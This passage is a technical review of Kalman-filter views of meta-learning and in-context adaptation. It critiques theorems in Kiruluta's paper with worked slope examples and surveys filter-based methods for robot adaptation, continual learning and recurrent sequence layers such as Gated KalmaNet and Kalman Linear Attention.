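where x_t is a short vector, the adaptation state, and the matrix B turns it into a change in all the weights. The state may drift as the text goes on. Each token provides one noisy observation of it, through a linear approximation of the token's loss around θ₀. The Kalman recursion then updates the mean and covariance of x_t.

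The gain is large while the task is uncertain and falls as evidence accumulates, so no learning-rate schedule is needed. A prompt resembles a set of experiments on the state, and it identifies the task only if its tokens' gradients cover all the directions in which the state can vary. A second example therefore adds less if it tests the same direction as the first. Kiruluta attributes few-shot learning to "covariance collapse", a rapid fall in uncertainty after a few informative tokens. The paper presents the filter as a probabilistic model of adaptation itself and doesn't assume that a transformer performs these updates internally.

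It also claims that gradient descent, natural gradient descent and MAML-style updates are "singular, noise-free limits" of the filter. Ollivier had already shown an exact equivalence for natural gradient descent, so that case needs no limit. The claim about plain gradient descent depends on the paper's Theorem 4.

### Which limit gives a gradient step

Theorem 4 keeps the covariance fixed at P₀ and lets the noise variance go to zero. The filter's update should then become a gradient step of size P₀. With one weight, the gain is

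K = xP / (x²P + R)

and as R goes to zero this approaches 1/x. P has cancelled out, so a prior variance ten times as large would give the same update, and P₀ can't be the step size. What remains is a normalised step, which moves the slope exactly far enough to fit the new point. With several weights, P still affects the direction of the step, but its overall scale cancels in the same way. The paper's proof sketch arrives at this normalised gain and then describes it as a preconditioned gradient step, without noticing that it differs from the formula in the theorem.

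The table shows each rule applied to the slope example, starting from 2 and taking (1, 5) first. The fixed steps use the gradient of half the squared error.

| Rule | Slope after (1, 5) | Slope after (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact filter, noise variance 1 | 3.5 | 3.17 |
| Exact filter, noise variance near 0 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Variance fixed at 1, noise variance near 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed gradient step of size 1, as in Theorem 4 | 5 | −3 |
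| Variance fixed at 1, noise variance 100 | 2.030 | 2.067 |
| Fixed gradient step of size 1/100 | 2.030 | 2.069 |

Under the theorem's assumptions, the filter's slope estimate moves to 5 and then to 3, but the theorem's formula gives 5 and then −3. The two agree on the first point only because its x is 1. If the loss were the full log-likelihood, which divides the squared error by the noise variance, the fixed step would grow without limit as that variance approached zero. A noise-free filter that does update its covariance ends at the least-squares slope of 3.4.

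At the opposite extreme, when R is much larger than x²P, the gain is close to xP/R, and the update is a plain gradient step of size P/R. The last two rows of the table differ by less than 0.002. A single observation then hardly changes P, so treating P as constant causes little error at first. The error grows as evidence accumulates. After 100 observations at x = 1 with noise variance 100, the true posterior variance has halved, and the step size should have halved too. Gradient descent with a fixed step therefore approximates Bayesian filtering while the data are uninformative compared with the prior. Aitchison's optimiser also behaves like SGD in this regime.

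MAML often works outside this regime. Its single step with α = 1/6 on the two points covers five sixths of the distance to the least-squares slope, so the data outweigh the prior. The step agrees with the posterior because the outer loop has tuned α to this support set, not because either limit applies. Taking several steps on the same support set is even harder to describe as filtering, since a filter that processes the same observation twice treats it as two independent pieces of evidence. The equivalence between early stopping and a prior describes that case better.

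### How fast the uncertainty shrinks

Kiruluta's Theorem 2 states that the covariance falls exponentially if the prompt keeps providing information about every direction of the state. The proof sketch shows that each stretch of tokens adds at least a fixed amount to the precision. But when precision grows linearly, the variance falls like 1/n, which is slower than exponentially. In the slope example with every x equal to 1, the variance is 1/2 after one observation, 1/11 after ten and 1/101 after a hundred. If each observation halved the variance, it would be below 1/1,000 after ten. Ollivier gives the same 1/t rate for a filter without drift.

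With drift, the variance doesn't approach zero. If the slope changes by a random amount of variance 1 between observations, the posterior variance levels off at about 0.62. Kiruluta notes in the appendix that the covariance has a bounded steady state when there is drift, which contradicts the theorem. Exponential decline is possible if there is no random drift and the matrix A shrinks the state at every step, but then the adaptation fades too.

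The qualitative idea is partly right, because the first few observations do reduce the variance enormously if the prior is very broad. With a prior variance of 100, one observation at x = 1 reduces it to 0.99. The further claim that uncertainty contracts before the mean converges is doubtful. In a filter with the correct model, the average squared error of the mean equals the posterior variance at every step, so a filter whose variance consistently fell faster than the squared error would be overconfident. Kiruluta reports such a lag in a regression experiment, but this may come from comparing the variance with the unsquared error, which falls like 1/√n when the squared error falls like 1/n.

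### What this filter needs in order to run

The method needs both gradients and weight changes, although Kiruluta contrasts it with MAML by saying that it works "without gradients or weight modification". The observation model multiplies B by the gradient of each token's loss with respect to the weights, which requires a backward pass or something equivalent. The stored weights θ₀ stay fixed, but the forward pass uses θ₀ + Bx, so the effective weights change, much as they do with a LoRA adapter. The method is closer to MAML with a small set of adaptable parameters than to a language model reading a prompt.

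The observation model for tokens also has a problem. It treats the token's loss under the correct weights for the task as a measurement, but computing that loss requires already knowing those weights. If the filter uses the loss at its current estimate instead, the prediction error is zero, apart from the error of the linear approximation, and the estimate never moves. In Ollivier's formulation, the observation is the outcome itself, and the error is the difference between the outcome and the predicted probabilities. The same change would repair Kiruluta's model. The general algorithm for labelled data in Kiruluta's paper doesn't have this problem, because it compares each label with a prediction.

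Kiruluta calls the two experiments sanity checks and describes them only in words, with no numbers. In the first, on synthetic regression, the filter converged faster and more steadily than SGD with a fixed step size. In the second, on a frozen transformer with an artificial shift in its outputs, uncertainty fell after a few tokens. An appendix lists adaptation converging in 5 to 10 samples as an expected outcome. The paper does not show that filtering beats fine-tuning on a real language task.

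The comparison with MAML also leaves out the outer loop. MAML learns its starting point from many tasks, whereas Kiruluta takes the filter's starting mean and covariance, as well as B, as given. Empirical Bayes could supply the starting mean and covariance, as it does in ALPaCA.

### Adaptation to a noisy robot

There are experimental results for methods that learn the filter's settings in an outer loop. In *Few-shot model-based adaptation in noisy conditions*, Arndt, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict where a hockey puck will stop after a robot hits it. Each task has its own friction and puck mass, and the model must infer their effects from a few hits.

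One network turns each hit and its noisy outcome into an estimate of a hidden vector and the estimate's variance. A Kalman filter combines these estimates, and a second network uses the filter's mean to predict the next hit. Training in simulation sets both networks and the filter's starting mean and covariance. During adaptation, the weights stay fixed and there are no gradient steps. The filter assumes the hidden vector drifts slightly, so its gain never reaches zero and it can follow slow changes.

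Arndt and colleagues compared this with an LSTM and with MAML, whose step size they also learned. In simulation, the filter and the LSTM were about equally accurate, and both beat MAML. When MAML was updated after every hit, its average error fell quickly at first but then settled at more than 20 cm. When it was updated after every eight hits, its final error was only slightly larger than that of the recurrent methods, but its error after the first few hits was much larger.

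We would expect this trade-off from a fixed step size. In the slope example with every x equal to 1, taking a step of 1/6 on each noisy point makes the average squared error level off at 1/11. The Kalman filter reaches that error after ten points and keeps improving. A smaller step would lower MAML's final error but slow its early progress.

On the real robot, the puck's final position varied by 5 to 10 cm (one standard deviation) when the same hit was repeated. The filter's prediction error fell below 14 cm after 8 hits, while the LSTM needed 12. MAML with four hits per update needed about 20 hits to match the recurrent methods. In a separate simulated task, the filter's advantage over the LSTM was largest with few samples and with more noise than in training.

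The comparison with the LSTM shows more about the value of an explicit covariance than the comparison with MAML, because MAML also differs from the filter in architecture. An LSTM can learn to reduce its gain as evidence accumulates, and it did as well as the filter on simulated pucks. The filter's built-in rule helped when conditions differed from training, where a learned rule is less reliable. Four fewer hits on two pucks is a modest improvement, but a useful one when each sample requires a real robot.

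### Learning a stream of tasks without forgetting

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another and is tested on all of them at the end. Gradient descent does badly here because steps on later tasks overwrite what the weights stored about earlier ones. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) replaces gradient steps with exact Bayesian updates of a small statistical model.

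As in the robot system, a trained network with fixed weights turns each example into a noisy observation of a hidden vector z and gives the observation's precision. For each component of z, the update adds the precisions and takes a precision-weighted average, as in the slope example. The order of the examples makes no difference, so later tasks can't overwrite earlier ones. This also makes the outer loop faster, because training can process a whole stream in parallel, whereas methods with gradient steps must process it one example at a time.

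Lee and colleagues choose such simple models because of a classical theorem. It states that only the exponential family of distributions, which includes the Gaussian, can condense any number of observations into a summary of fixed size. The posterior over a neural network's weights has no such summary, so a fixed-size memory must lose some information.

They report significantly better performance than earlier methods on a wide range of benchmarks, with substantially less computation. It is less clear how much of this comes from tracking uncertainty, because keeping the networks fixed would by itself prevent a good deal of forgetting. The update is exact for z, but information that the encoder discards is lost before it reaches z. ALPaCA is a special case of the framework.

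### Sequence layers with a Kalman gain

Several recurrent layers for language models store pairs of keys and values in a matrix M and update it at each token. DeltaNet, one of the best known, takes a gradient step on the squared error ‖Mk − v‖² for the current pair, as a TTT layer with a linear inner model does. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, show that this is a Kalman filter whose covariance stays at the identity. With noise variance r and keys of length 1, the gain is the key multiplied by

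β = 1 / (1 + r)

This formula gives β = 1 when there is no noise, so the layer fits the new pair exactly, and β close to 1/r, the small fixed step, when there is a lot of noise. The normalised step and the plain one have the same form here because every key has the same length. DeltaNet can learn a different β for each token, but it doesn't track which directions earlier keys have covered. In the example with an intercept, an identity covariance would leave the slope unchanged after the observation at x = 0.

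Gated KalmaNet takes the earlier keys into account by solving a ridge regression on all the pairs so far, with less weight on older ones. It needs only two running sums: H, the sum of kkᵀ, and U, the sum of vkᵀ. For a query q the output is

U(H + λI)⁻¹q

Inverting a matrix at every token would be too slow, so the layer runs a few steps of Chebyshev iteration, an accelerated form of gradient descent. The layer therefore uses gradient steps to compute a Kalman filter's output.

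Peng and colleagues make λ proportional to the size of H to avoid numerical errors in low-precision arithmetic. In the exact filter, the prior instead keeps a fixed strength and loses influence as data accumulate. With a single weight, the layer's estimate would be the least-squares value divided by a constant, regardless of how many pairs it had processed. MAML's implied prior has the opposite fault, becoming looser as the data become more informative.

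They trained models with 2.8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The first column of scores averages eight common-sense tests, and the other two show scores on tests of extracting facts from a text.

| Layer | Common sense | FDA | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 63.5 | 58.5 | 72.3 |
| Gated KalmaNet | 65.6 | 12.9 | 51.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.7 | 8.3 | 44.3 |
| DeltaNet | 56.9 | 11.8 | 46.1 |
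| Mamba 2 | 63.8 | 7.7 | 41.1 |

Tracking the covariance improved on the best of the other recurrent layers in every column, but only by about one to five points. It made little difference to the main weakness of a fixed-size state, which is poor recall of details.

After further training on long documents, Gated KalmaNet outperformed the other recurrent layers by a relative margin of at least 10% at answering questions from long texts and using retrieved documents, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. On synthetic recall tasks, it kept up with them at 4,000 tokens but fell behind at longer contexts. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer learns from natural text which information to keep, so it has no basis for choosing among random strings. None of the models did much better than chance at in-context learning from many examples, so a better gain inside the layer did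 not improve few-shot learning at this scale.

Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, make the opposite compromise. Gated KalmaNet tracks correlations between directions but assumes that the stored quantity doesn't drift, and uses the lower weight on old pairs as a substitute. Kalman Linear Attention (KLA) models drift explicitly but keeps only a separate variance for each component of the state. For one component, the precision changes at each token by

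new precision = old precision / (a² + p × old precision) + k² × token precision

where a is the decay factor and p the drift variance. The network sets the token precision from the input, so it can treat some tokens as more reliable than others. In the slope example, the precision is 2 after the first point. Without drift, the second point raises it to 2 + 4 = 6. With a drift variance of 1, it becomes 2/3 + 4 = 4.67, so later observations keep more influence.

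The division makes this recursion nonlinear, and nonlinear recurrences usually have to run one token at a time, which is slow on modern hardware. But each update is a ratio of two linear functions of the old precision, and multiplying 2 × 2 matrices combines successive updates into one update of the same form, so the layer can process a whole sequence in parallel. If the drift variance is zero, the denominator is constant and the recursion becomes linear, with a fixed rate of forgetting.

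Shaj and colleagues tested KLA on the task of tracking the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. One or two KLA blocks solved it, while transformers and linear recurrent models needed more layers as the sequences grew. The task has no noise, so KLA's advantage comes from its nonlinear update and is not evidence that it handles uncertainty better. In language models with 45 and 180 million weights, replacing the last attention layer with KLA gave higher average accuracy on eight common-sense tests than attention alone or the other hybrids they tried.
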